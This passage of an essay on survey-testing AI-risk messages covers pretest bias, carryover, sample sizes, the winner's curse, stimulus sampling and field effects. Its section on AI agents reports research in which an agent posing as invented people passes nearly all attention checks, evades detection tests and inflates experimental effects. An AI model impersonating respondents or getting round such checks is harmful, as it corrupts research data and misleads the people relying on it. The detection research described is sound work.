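The invented present-harm text has a true effect of 6 points, estimated with a standard error of 2.2. Without a pretest there is no bias, so the typical error is 2.2 points. If a pretest has the average effect that Jordan and colleagues found, the estimate will average 4.8 points, a bias of 1.2, with a standard error of 1.1. The typical error is then about 1.6 points, so the pretest is worth including. The design without a pretest becomes more accurate only once each group has about 2,600 people. If the pretest shrinks the effects of both texts by the same proportion, their order stays the same.

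Putting more questions between the first and second measurement made little difference to the shrinkage. Effects were if anything slightly smaller when the measurements were further apart, although Jordan and colleagues had expected the shrinkage to be worst when they were close together. An organisation can therefore use a pretest even in a very short survey.

The direction of the bias is not entirely settled. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* reports two experiments in which asking repeatedly gave larger effects, and attributes this to respondents having a chance to revise their opinion. Its subject is closer to AI risk messages than that of most of the other experiments discussed here, but the replication by Jordan and colleagues is much broader, so shrinkage is the better default assumption.

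A riskier way to save money is to show everyone both versions, with half the sample seeing them in the opposite order. The first version may then affect answers to the second. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that when researchers combine both rounds, the estimate approaches

$$\tau + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect of the message and $\delta$ is the average carryover from seeing the placebo first minus the average carryover from seeing the message first. Suppose the present-harm text raises support by 6 points and 4 of those points remain when the same people read about gardening. The gardening text leaves nothing behind, so $\delta$ is −4 and the combined estimate is 4 points. The more lasting the message, the more this design understates it.

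Researchers often test for a carryover gap and combine the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has less power than the test for the message's own effect, so it can easily miss a gap. It failed to detect an artificial gap that they added to data from Clifford, Sheagley and Piston. They still endorse the design, because the published conclusions they checked would survive plausible gaps, but they want researchers to explain why carryover should be equal. Equal carryover is easier to justify for the experiment they reanalysed, which changed only whether a question said "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", than for a text written to change someone's mind. An organisation that has already used the design can analyse the first round alone, as an ordinary survey experiment.

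### Inattentive respondents and AI agents

Online panels attract people who take many surveys for money. In the study by Jordan and colleagues, the median respondent from Prolific had taken at least 30 surveys in the past month, while the median was two for a panel that recruits its members by random sampling. Frequent survey-takers can still answer carefully. Less than 1 percent of the Prolific respondents failed two or more of six quality checks, compared with about 12 percent of those from Lucid, another supplier.

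Inattention usually makes a message look weaker. If a fifth of each group skips the text, a 6-point effect on readers shows up as 4.8 points. Inattention can also distort baseline levels. Random answers on a slider from 0 to 100 average 50, so if one person in ten answers at random and the rest put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent on average, the poll's average will be 23 percent.

AI agents that answer surveys could instead make a message look stronger than it is. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that takes surveys as invented people. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention-check trials, and each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood also gave it an experiment that Mummolo and Peterson had used, on whether Americans would support a strike against a country developing nuclear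 weapons. When the country was a democracy, support was 9 points lower among their human respondents and 34 points lower among the agent's invented people. The agent usually identified the hypothesis correctly. In a second experiment, on welfare, it inflated the effect by only 3 points.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey is much easier than getting into a managed panel. To get in, an agent would need a credible account history and would have to evade checks on its device and behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is fair. Westwood showed what an agent could do but did not measure how many agents were doing it.

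Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, came closer to measuring this. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on people who took the survey in person, then used the five best tests on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on a service that recruits through Mechanical Turk. The Prolific rate was not significantly higher than the 2.4 percent among people tested in person. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1.

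These shares allow a rough estimate of how much agents could inflate a measured effect. Suppose every flagged respondent were an agent like Westwood's, with an effect of 34 points, and everyone else responded like the humans, with an effect of 9. At 6 percent agents, the measured effect would be 10.5 points. At 41 percent it would be about 19, more than double the human figure. These estimates are pessimistic, since some flagged respondents were surely people pasting text or looking up answers. Westwood also didn't test messages about AI, so we can't assume that agents would exaggerate the effects of those messages by as much.

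Other estimates also differ greatly between suppliers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably containing AI-written text, but around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth. People who use chatbots for only part of a survey are harder to count. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may have read everything and still answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* adds that many apparent bots are people in other countries who know little English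 and fake their eligibility to get paid.

The choice of supplier therefore matters a good deal to an organisation testing AI risk messages. Jost also recommends measuring how long people spend on the page with the message and asking them afterwards what it said, because experienced respondents can pass standard attention checks without engaging with the text. The organisation should use those answers only to judge how many people read the message. Dropping the people who did not read it could make the groups uneven, as may have happened to Hou and colleagues. Checks placed before the message avoid this problem, because the message cannot affect how people answer them.

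## How different are messages in effect, and how many respondents does it take to tell?

Even with good questions and attentive respondents, an organisation can choose the weaker of two texts. The risk depends on how many people take the survey and how much the texts differ in effect. Testing is a waste of money if all competent texts work about equally well, but even a modest test could pay for itself if some work twice as well as others. The best evidence on how much texts differ comes from election campaigns, which have tested far more messages than AI campaigners have.

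### An archive of campaign advertisements

In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed 146 survey experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, an ad-testing company. The 51 campaigns tested 617 video ads on about half a million respondents. Every ad aimed to win support for a Democrat or reduce support for a Republican. Respondents watched either an ad or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, how favourably they felt towards the candidate, or both. Hewitt and colleagues converted the answers to a 0 to 100 scale.

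Collections of published experiments usually contain too many successes, because researchers often don't publish null results and campaigns may withhold embarrassing or valuable findings. Swayable shared every experiment of this kind, whatever its result, so the archive is free of this publication bias. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which benefits if campaigns believe that testing is worthwhile. The other four analysed the data independently and had permission to publish whatever they found, though Hewitt had worked for the company in 2020.

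The table gives the results for vote choice. "Downballot" elections are for offices below the presidency. The spread of true effects is the standard deviation of the ads' effects, excluding sampling noise.

| Elections | Respondents per ad | Average effect (points) | Spread of true effects (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 2.3 | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.0) |
| 2020 downballot | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 (0 to 0.9) |
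| 2020 presidential | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |

The text of the article gives the 2018 spread as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.

These differences are small in absolute terms. But the standard deviation across ads is about half the average effect, so an ad one standard deviation above the average is about 50 percent more persuasive than the average ad. If true effects follow a bell curve, about one ad in six is at least that persuasive.

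The interval for the 2020 downballot ads reaches zero, so those ads may all have been equally good at winning votes. They did differ in how much they improved people's feelings towards the candidate, with a spread of 0.85 points. The 2018 average is also uncertain. Some surveys that year let people answer "no opinion", and the placebo group chose that answer more often, probably because fewer of them had heard of the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues left those answers out, which may have raised or lowered the estimated effects of all the ads in a survey together. That would change the average but barely change the spread.

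### Separating real differences from noise

If 100 ads had exactly the same true effect, a test would still produce 100 different estimates, because each ad would have a slightly different audience. Meta-analysis, a set of methods for combining many estimates, can separate this noise from real differences. Sampling errors are unrelated to the true effects, so the variances of the two (their squared standard deviations) add up:

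$$\text{variance of the estimates} = \tau^2 + \text{average } SE^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects. Researchers can calculate each estimate's standard error from the number of respondents and how much their answers vary. They then subtract the variance due to sampling error from the variance of the estimates to get an estimate of $\tau^2$. Suppose the estimates for a set of ads have a standard deviation of 1 point and each has a standard error of 0.9. Sampling error would account for about 81% of the variance in the estimates, leaving 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the estimate of $\tau$ would be about 0.44 points.

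Hewitt and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, which accounts for the placebo group shared by all the ads in an experiment. If that group happens to give unusually low answers, all the ads look good together. They also ran their method on simulated ads with identical effects, and it falsely detected differences about 5 percent of the time, the expected rate. The spread in effects was only slightly smaller when they compared ads within the same experiment, so it doesn't come mainly from some audiences or elections being easier to influence than others.

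### How many respondents a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. To reach it, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to be statistically significant, plus 0.84 so that an unlucky sample hides it only one time in five. With $n$ people in each of two groups, and answers with variance $\sigma^2$, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. If the true difference is $d$, each group therefore needs

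$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

When a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, and detecting a 4-point difference ($d$ = 0.04) takes about 2,450 people per group. Halving the difference quadruples the sample needed, so detecting a 1-point difference takes about 39,000 per group.

If the organisation's two texts truly differ by 3 points, a test with 1,000 people per group, like the invented one, would have about a 27 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 4,400 people per group. Comparing how messages affect different kinds of people takes even larger samples, as a later section explains.

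Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, assume that a three-minute online survey costs $0.75 per respondent. At that price, comparing two texts would cost about $59,000 if the test had to detect a 1-point difference, and about $3,700 if it had to detect a 4-point difference. Adding a pretest, with the gain in precision and the shrinkage that Jordan and colleagues found, would cut the sample needed to detect a 1-point difference from 39,000 people per group to about 15,000.

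The ads in the archive differed by less than most tests can detect. If true effects have a spread of 0.5 points, two ads picked at random will differ by about 0.56 points on average. Suppose answers on the 0-to-100 scale still have a standard deviation of 20 after researchers account for party, age and other traits. Detecting a 0.56-point difference would then take nearly 20,000 people per ad, but the 2020 downballot tests had 348.

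### Choosing a winner

Campaigns rarely need to be that certain. They have to run something, so they can choose the ad with the highest score. But the winning ad's score will usually overstate its true effect, because an ad is more likely to come first if chance raised its score. This is known as the winner's curse.

Suppose a group of AI campaigners tests a large set of messages on 500 people each. The true effects again have a spread of 0.5 points, and the residual standard deviation is 20. The noise in each message's average score has a variance of 20²/500 = 0.8, while the true effects have a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. The best message scores 3 points above the average message. The best estimate of its true lead is

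$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.8} \times 3 \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards the average. A true lead of 3 points would put this message six standard deviations above the average, which almost never happens. The message is much more likely to be slightly better than average and to have had a very favourable sample.

The campaigners should still use the message, but they shouldn't expect it to be 3 points better than average. If true effects follow a bell curve, it has about a 95 percent chance of being better than the average message. A measured lead of 3 points would also be unusual. In a test of ten such messages, the winner would typically score about 1.6 points above the average, and its true effect would be about 0.4 points above the average. If the average effect is 1.2 points, as in the 2020 downballot elections,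 the winner would still be about a third more persuasive than the average message.

How much to shrink a result depends on the sample size and the spread of effects across messages. With 5,000 people per message, about three-quarters of a lead would be real, compared with 3 percent with 45 people. If the spread were 1.4 points, as in 2018, about 70 percent of a lead would be real even with 500 people per message.

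The same reasoning applies to the organisation's two texts, whose 3-point difference wasn't statistically significant. If texts about AI vary as much as the 2018 ads did, the best estimate is that the present-harm text is about 1.3 points better, and there is roughly an 80 percent chance that it is the better of the two. If both cost the same to print, the staff should choose it. Statistical significance is a sensible standard for announcing that one text works better, but it is too strict for someone who has to pick one anyway.

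Another way to check a winning message is to test it again. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes a COVID-19 message about reciprocity that had seemed to make people more willing to follow public health advice. When the researchers retested it about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, they found no significant effect. They suggest that the earlier result may have been a false positive, or that Americans' views of the pandemic had hardened by then.

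### How AI risk tests compare

The next table applies the sample-size formula to several tests of AI messages. It gives the smallest difference between two messages that each test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting if respondents answered only once, after reading. The figures for Hoes and Gilardi assume that the four groups in each sample were the same size.

| Test | People per message | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) | Equivalent on an evenly split yes-or-no question |
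|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 25 | 0.79 | 40 points |
| AI Impacts | 45 | 0.59 | 30 points |
| Hou and colleagues | 175 | 0.30 | 15 points |
| GovAI | 500 | 0.18 | 9 points |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 750 to 1,200 | 0.14 to 0.11 | 7 to 6 points |

Both AI Impacts and Hou and colleagues also questioned people before they read anything, which could roughly halve the figures for those two studies. Even so, all of these differences are much larger than those in the campaign archive, where the widest spread, in 2018, was about 0.03 standard deviations. The table leaves out the MaxDiff test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which did not measure opinions.

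Small samples matter most when researchers conclude that two messages work equally well. Hou and colleagues included their "Doomsday" packet partly to check that a single reading session could change opinions. It could, but that doesn't show the study could have detected a small difference between human-sounding and neutral wording. They also used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and concluded that the wording has either no immediate effect or a small one. A small effect could still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

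Messages about AI risk may differ from one another in effect more than campaign ads do. In the archive, both the average effect and the spread were smallest in the presidential race, where voters already knew the candidates well. Most people have thought less about AI policy than about Donald Trump, so a good message may change their minds more. None of the AI tests in the table is large enough to estimate the spread well. Until one is, the campaign figures are a reasonable guide, though they may be too low for AI messages.

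### Can theory or experience replace a test?

If tests need so many people, it would help to know in advance what works. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants record features of each ad, including its tone, messenger, emotional appeal, production quality and use of facts. They then looked at whether ads with a given feature had larger effects.

They made 39 such comparisons across different sets of elections, and only one gave a statistically significant result in the same direction each time. Ads that the assistants rated as "pushy" did more to improve feelings towards the candidate in both sets of 2020 elections, but they did not consistently win more votes. The assistants also agreed poorly on which ads were pushy. Features that went with stronger effects in 2018 often did not in 2020.

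This counts against simple rules such as "angry ads work best." It is weaker evidence that tone or emotion makes no difference. If a feature gave a modest advantage everywhere, and the data from each of three sets of elections had a 50 percent chance of revealing it, the result would be significant in all three only one time in eight. According to the corrected figures in the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the main features together accounted for 0 to 39 percent of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the elections. The top figure is not trivial, but to benefit, a campaign would have to know beforehand which features would matter that year.

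Experienced campaigners might still recognise a good message without being able to state a rule. For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment. They then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages had worked. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that each message was a couple of sentences long. One was that legalising marijuana would increase crime, and another was that it would free up money for things like mental health counselling.

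The practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, and once Broockman and colleagues accounted for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully better at predicting. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on the issue did no better. Cosmos reports that 65 percent of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91 percent had helped to develop political messages. But 72 percent were Democrats, so the result may be less reliable for Republican practitioners.

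Some of the predictions' apparent inaccuracy may come from noise in the measured effects, since the experiment collected about 390 responses per message. In the example with 500 people per message, even predictions from someone who knew every message's true effect would correlate only about 0.5 with the measured effects. This noise makes good and bad forecasters look more alike unless researchers correct for it. However, it seems unlikely to hide a large advantage for practitioners, because they made nearly 23,000 predictions.

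Other studies have produced mixed results. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' willingness to wear masks. All three groups overestimated the effects, but the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. The experts' advantage may have come from expecting smaller effects, which wouldn't help a campaign choose between messages. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed predictions by 640 behavioural scientists across five studies. The predictions were no better, and often worse, than those from simple rules such as assuming that interventions have no effect.

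The staff of an AI organisation probably have less practice at persuasion than these political professionals, so their confidence that one text will persuade better than another should count for little. Their judgment is still useful for checking a text's accuracy and for writing several different drafts to test.

### When testing pays for itself

Hewitt and colleagues used the spread of effects in their archive to simulate how much a typical US Senate campaign should spend on testing. They assumed that producing an ad costs $15,000, testing it costs $2.50 per respondent, and advertising without testing wins one vote for every $200. For media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, the best choice was to spend about 10 to 13 percent on making and testing alternatives. Testing would gain a campaign with $1 million about 1,600 votes, on top of the about 5,000 it could expect without testing.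 A campaign with $5 million would gain about 15,200, on top of about 25,000. Larger campaigns benefit more because they can afford to test more ads and show the winner to more people.

These gains depend on two assumptions. One is that differences between ads shrink in proportion when ordinary viewers see them outside a survey, which a later section examines. The other is that a winning ad keeps its advantage until the campaign runs it. Hewitt and colleagues found some support for this in tests of policy ads that other researchers had repeated after six months, where ads that did better the first time tended to do better again.

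Most AI organisations have much smaller budgets than a Senate campaign. Tappin and Hewitt ran a similar analysis for public health campaigns with $105,000 to spend, about the average for COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on social media. Each message cost $1,000 to make. Their best guess for the spread in effects between messages was 0.4 times the average effect, but the evidence varied widely, with a median of 0.27 across ten studies of health messages and 0.95 across three studies of political videos. They also assumed a moderate correlation of 0.5 between a message's effect in a survey and its effect in a real campaign.

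A small test of two messages on 900 people would then increase the campaign's impact by about 4 percent. A test of seven messages on 4,500 people, the best size under these assumptions, would increase it by about 8 percent. But if messages differ less than expected, have smaller effects and perform less predictably outside the survey, the small test would reduce the campaign's impact by 2 percent and the larger one by 8 percent, because money spent on testing can't go towards reaching people. An organisation that is unsure how much its messages differ in effect therefore risks less with a small test.

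These figures suggest roughly how large a campaign must be for a test to be worth the money. The small test costs $2,675, including producing both messages, and the message it selects would have to be about 6 percent more effective to produce the 4 percent gain. At that rate, the test breaks even for a campaign with a total budget of roughly $30,000. An organisation that has already written both messages pays only $675 for the respondents, so it breaks even at around $12,000. Tappin and Hewitt also recommend that health organisations share resources and findings. AI organisations could do the same by funding one large test together, since each could then use the winning message without paying the full cost of the test.

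## Can a test of a few texts show which framing works?

If the present-harm text wins the organisation's test, the staff will probably conclude that the present-harm framing works better. They will then write their next leaflet and video about people alive today, and they may advise other groups to do the same. But they tested only one text for each framing, and each framing could be written in many other ways. The present-harm text may have won just because it was better written. Even if both texts were equally well written, readers may have reacted to something other than whose lives were at stake.

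### One text standing in for many

In the MaxDiff test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, for example, the mental health theme had a low average largely because of one of its three messages, the line about an AI therapist. Readers may have found the line confusing or too short to work as a story, or they may have noticed that it starts by praising the AI. With a different message in its place, the theme could have looked neutral rather than unpopular.

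Trippenbach and his co-authors argue that theme matters more than tactic, because messages about jobs and children did well whatever the framing. The messages about children also scored most alike, so that theme's result depends less on any single message. But three messages are a small sample of what a writer could say about a subject, and the researchers acknowledge that they could compare only a limited number. The low score for existential risk also rests on three messages, although extinction came last in the British trial too.

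Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that an experiment with one example per category has in effect a sample of one, however many people take part. They describe research on child witnesses, in which some studies found that jurors trusted children less than adults, some found the opposite, and some found no difference. Researchers had typically filmed one child and one adult giving the same scripted testimony. When Wells and two colleagues compared 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

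The mistake is easy to miss. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists a description of an invented study in which a man and a woman asked strangers for directions, and the researcher concluded that people help men more. Fewer than 15 percent of the faculty members objected that the study had used only one man and one woman. When the description named them as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63 percent did. Naming the writers would help with message tests too. People who read that "Maria's leaflet beat Tom's" wonder whether Maria is the better writer, a possibility they could overlook if they read that "present harm beats the long future."

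Adding a second text for each framing helps less than it might seem. Suppose the two framings are equally good on average, and the test is large enough to rank all four texts correctly. Both texts with one framing will still beat both texts with the other a third of the time. With three texts per framing, the chance that all the texts with one framing beat all the texts with the other is one in ten, and with four it is about one in 35.

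### Why more respondents do not solve the problem

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for what he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". They treated their participants as a sample from a larger population, but analysed the words they had chosen as if no other words existed. Psycholinguists changed their methods as a result. Social psychologists were slower to do so, and *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) faults them for seldom taking the sampling of materials into account.

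Applied to AI risk, Clark's argument means treating each text as a random draw from all the texts that writers could produce with the same framing. Each text's true effect is the framing's average effect plus or minus something peculiar to that text. If researchers test $k$ texts per framing and divide $n$ respondents equally among them, the standard error of the difference between the two framings is

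$$SE = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)}$$

where $\tau$ is the spread of true effects among texts with the same framing and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's answers. Adding respondents shrinks only the second term. The table assumes a spread of 2 percentage points and a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly.

| Texts per framing | Respondents per framing | Standard error of the difference between framings |
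|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.1 points |

Ten texts with 100 readers each provide more information about the framings than one text with 100,000 readers. In the organisation's invented test, the present-harm text led by 3 points. The interval for that lead is −1.4 to 7.4 when comparing the two texts, but about −4 to 10 when comparing the two framings.

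A bigger sample can even do harm. Suppose long-future texts are 2 points better on average, and texts within each framing have a spread of 2 points. A randomly chosen present-harm text will still beat a randomly chosen long-future text about 24 percent of the time. If the staff happen to write such a pair, a small test will probably be inconclusive, but a huge one will convince them that the weaker framing is stronger. Wells and Windschitl call this a diametrical error.

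*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* shows that, for the same reason, power typically stays below 100 percent no matter how many participants researchers add. This problem can mislead an entire body of research. Psychologists once studied a "risky shift", a supposed tendency of groups to take bigger risks than individuals. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, nearly all of that work used a single set of materials, which later proved highly unrepresentative.

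Nobody can draw texts at random from everything people might write. Wells and Windschitl accept this, and don't think every study needs a large sample of materials. But an organisation could ask several writers for a few short texts each, because ten texts by one person will probably share that person's strengths and weaknesses.

### A study with 336 arguments

Blumenau and Lauderdale took this approach to British politics in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (2021). They chose 14 types of argument, such as appeals to expertise, metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives. For each type, they prepared one argument for and one against each of 12 policies, adapting many from debates in Parliament. In 2019, they showed each of 3,317 people pairs of these arguments on four of the policies and asked which argument in each pair was more persuasive.

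Appeals to expertise did best on average, while metaphors and personal attacks did worst. The other types differed only modestly, and there was only about an even chance that expertise was truly the strongest type. Arguments of the same type differed much more than the types themselves did. Comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for nationalising the railways, but among the least persuasive for closing large shops on Boxing Day. Some appeals to expertise were among the study's weakest arguments. Someone who had tested each type on a single policy could have reached almost any conclusion about which type works best.

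Some of this variation seems to reflect how well a type of argument suits an issue, rather than poor writing. When a type worked well in favour of a policy, it also tended to work well against it (a correlation of 0.44). A test about AI alone might therefore find less variation among texts with the same framing. Of seven other features that Blumenau and Lauderdale measured, including emotional language and readability, only length clearly mattered, with longer arguments doing somewhat better. If the organisation's present-harm text is also its longer text, the staff may credit the framing with an effect that came from the extra length.

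Ratings of persuasiveness can be misleading, so Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment with 6,600 new respondents. One group read the strongest arguments for a policy and the weakest against it, and another read the reverse. Support was higher in the first group for all 12 policies. The largest gap was 19 points, for a sugar tax, and gaps were larger where the earlier ratings had predicted larger ones.

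That result is more favorable to methods like MaxDiff than most of the evidence on perceived persuasiveness. But these respondents compared arguments about the same policy, and the second experiment used only the extremes. People comparing a message about jobs with one about extinction may pick the danger that already worries them more.

### What else does a framing change?

The staff can reduce the problem of uneven writing by using matched texts. They could write one text saying that AI might escape human control and cause human extinction, then give it two different endings. One ending would add that everyone alive today would die, and the other that future generations would never be born. Any weakness in the shared wording would affect both versions. The staff would still need several such pairs, because in any one pair, one ending may be clumsier than the other.

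Even when texts are carefully matched, readers may draw conclusions that the writers did not intend. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem with a scenario about a country developing nuclear weapons. To learn how democracy itself affects support for war, they told some of their 3,080 American respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, then asked whether they would support an attack on it. But people who read "democracy" also thought the country was richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be an American ally. The groups' beliefs about the country differed on all ten background characteristics that Dafoe and colleagues asked about.

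Two versions are information equivalent if they change readers' beliefs about the feature under study without changing their other relevant beliefs. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because differences in those other beliefs arise after people start reading. Readers can reasonably infer whatever usually goes with the feature in the real world. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Adding details about alliances and trade made beliefs about those subjects more similar between versions, but had little effect on differences in beliefs about religion or wealth.

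Dafoe and colleagues had more success keeping readers' other beliefs equal when chance decided a country's form of government within the story. A president either survived an assassination attempt and democracy continued, or died and the army took over. Their main finding, that people are less likely to support attacking a democracy, held in every design, so unequal beliefs do not always overturn a result. It is hard to think of a similar accident that would decide whether an AI catastrophe matters for the living or for the unborn.

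The two endings about AI could easily differ in more than whose lives they mention. The table lists four possible differences, each with a question that would detect it and a change to both texts that might remove it.

| Belief | What readers of the long-future ending may think | Question to add | Change to both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The danger is centuries away | When, if ever, could this happen? | Say that it could happen within 20 years |
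| Likelihood | Something so remote is just speculation | How likely is this in your lifetime? | Give the same expert estimate |
| Severity | The catastrophe would be total, whereas the other ending suggests there might be survivors | How many people would survive? | Say that nobody would survive |
| Strangeness | This is science fiction, or a philosopher's concern | How much does this sound like science fiction? | Name the same well-known scientists who share the concern |

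The staff should ask these questions after the main question about safety tests, so that they cannot influence its answers. If readers of the long-future ending support safety tests less and also expect the catastrophe much later, the staff could not conclude that people care little about future generations, because the later date might explain the lower support. They could not conclude that the date caused it either, because people who expect a late catastrophe may differ in other ways from those who expect an early one.

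To find out, they could change what readers believe about the date. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, recommend giving some respondents information about the relevant belief and withholding it from others. Here, they would test each ending with and without the statement that extinction could happen within 20 years, which makes four versions. If the present-harm ending leads by 3 points without the date but by only 1 point with it, and readers believed the date, then different assumptions about timing probably account for about 2 of the 3 points.

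Such a test is expensive because detecting a 2-point change in the gap with 80 percent power would take about 19,600 people per version, or more than 78,000 in total. The added questions cost much less, and a text may well shift beliefs about the date more than it shifts support for a policy. It makes sense to start with the questions and pay for extra versions only if the answers differ substantially.

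The staff also need to decide which beliefs are part of the framing. Part of the case for caring about the long future is that extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. If the staff made both texts convey an equally large loss, they would remove much of the argument they wanted to test. They could give the same extinction date in both texts without this problem, because extinction would destroy the long future whether it happened next decade or in 500 years.

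### Does a communicator need to know why a text works?

A campaigner could reply that an organisation with one leaflet to print only needs to know which text works, not why. Dafoe and colleagues' distinctions support this reply. Researchers need information equivalence to isolate the effect of one belief, but not to find out how people react to a text, because readers of the printed leaflet will make the same inferences as readers in the survey.

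The reply is right about choosing among finished texts. If texts with the same framing vary as much as Blumenau and Lauderdale's arguments did, the best text may come from the framing that is weaker on average. The staff should therefore write several texts with each framing and test them all, rather than choose a framing first and then polish one text.

Much of the published advice is about framing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends that the whole field talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. People who follow that advice will write their own texts, so they need to know whether the advantage comes from the theme or from the few particular sentences tested.

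Why a text succeeds can also matter for honesty. Suppose the present-harm text does best because many readers take it to mean that scientists expect extinction within a year. Readers of the leaflet would probably make the same mistake. If the organisation had asked test readers when they thought scientists expected extinction, it could correct the text before printing it.

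## Does an effect from one exposure in a survey carry over to real campaigns?

In the invented test, the present-harm text raised support for safety tests by 6 points. A survey company paid the respondents to read the text once. They heard no counterarguments, and some had never seen the argument before. Most people who receive a leaflet at home will glance at it and throw it away, and those who do read it also follow the news and hear from AI companies. Any of these differences could make the effect smaller. This wouldn't change which text the staff should choose if both effects shrank by the same proportion, because the text that did better in the survey would still make the better leaflet.

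### Paid attention

In *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight*, Shenker-Osorio (2025), a consultant to progressive campaigns in the United States, doubts that messages that win in surveys do as well in real campaigns. She argues that winning messages tend to sound like a reasonable adult making a solid argument, which rarely stops anyone scrolling, and a message has to reach people before it can persuade them.

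*Not Getting the Message on Climate* (Carnes and Henderson, 2025) reports three experiments on this question. In the first, a non-profit that promotes conservative solutions to climate change sent postcards in a large direct-mail campaign. Earlier survey experiments had suggested that the messages would work, but the postcards did not change key attitudes to climate change. In the second, identical postcards shown in a survey did change attitudes, but only when the survey required people to pay attention to them. The third was another mail campaign, in which postcards with eye-catching scratch-off panels did no better than standard ones.

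The survey experiment is the most informative of the three because it used the same postcards as the mail campaign, so their content alone can't explain why they failed in the mail. The scratch-off result suggests that it is hard to get people's attention with a gimmick, though it covers only one.

A mail campaign could also have a real effect that is too small for most field experiments to detect. Suppose one household in 20 reads the organisation's leaflet as carefully as the survey respondents did, and the others ignore it. The average effect on everyone who receives it is then 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 points. A field experiment would need about 436,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect on an evenly split yes-or-no question. A much smaller experiment would usually miss it, even though the leaflet had persuaded some readers.

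Inattention can also change which text has the larger effect. If only 2 percent of households read the present-harm leaflet when it is mailed, its 6-point effect in the survey shrinks to an average of 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 points. A more unusual headline about unborn generations might get 5 percent of households to read the other leaflet, and its 3-point survey effect would then average 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 points.

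Some campaigns can get people's attention in other ways. For *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants held brief doorstep conversations with 158 Americans and read them a script about the scientific consensus on climate change. Researchers had mostly tested this message in the lab. The study reported a shift in beliefs. A person at the door is harder to ignore than a postcard but also harder to disagree with, so politeness may account for part of the shift. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only a large effect.

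Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* describes a month-long online campaign that showed conservative voters in two congressional districts climate videos featuring speakers they were likely to trust. The researchers compared 1,600 surveys from before and after the campaign and found that Republicans had become more accepting of climate science. The videos differed from the postcards in medium, messenger and number of exposures, so nobody can tell from the two studies which difference mattered.

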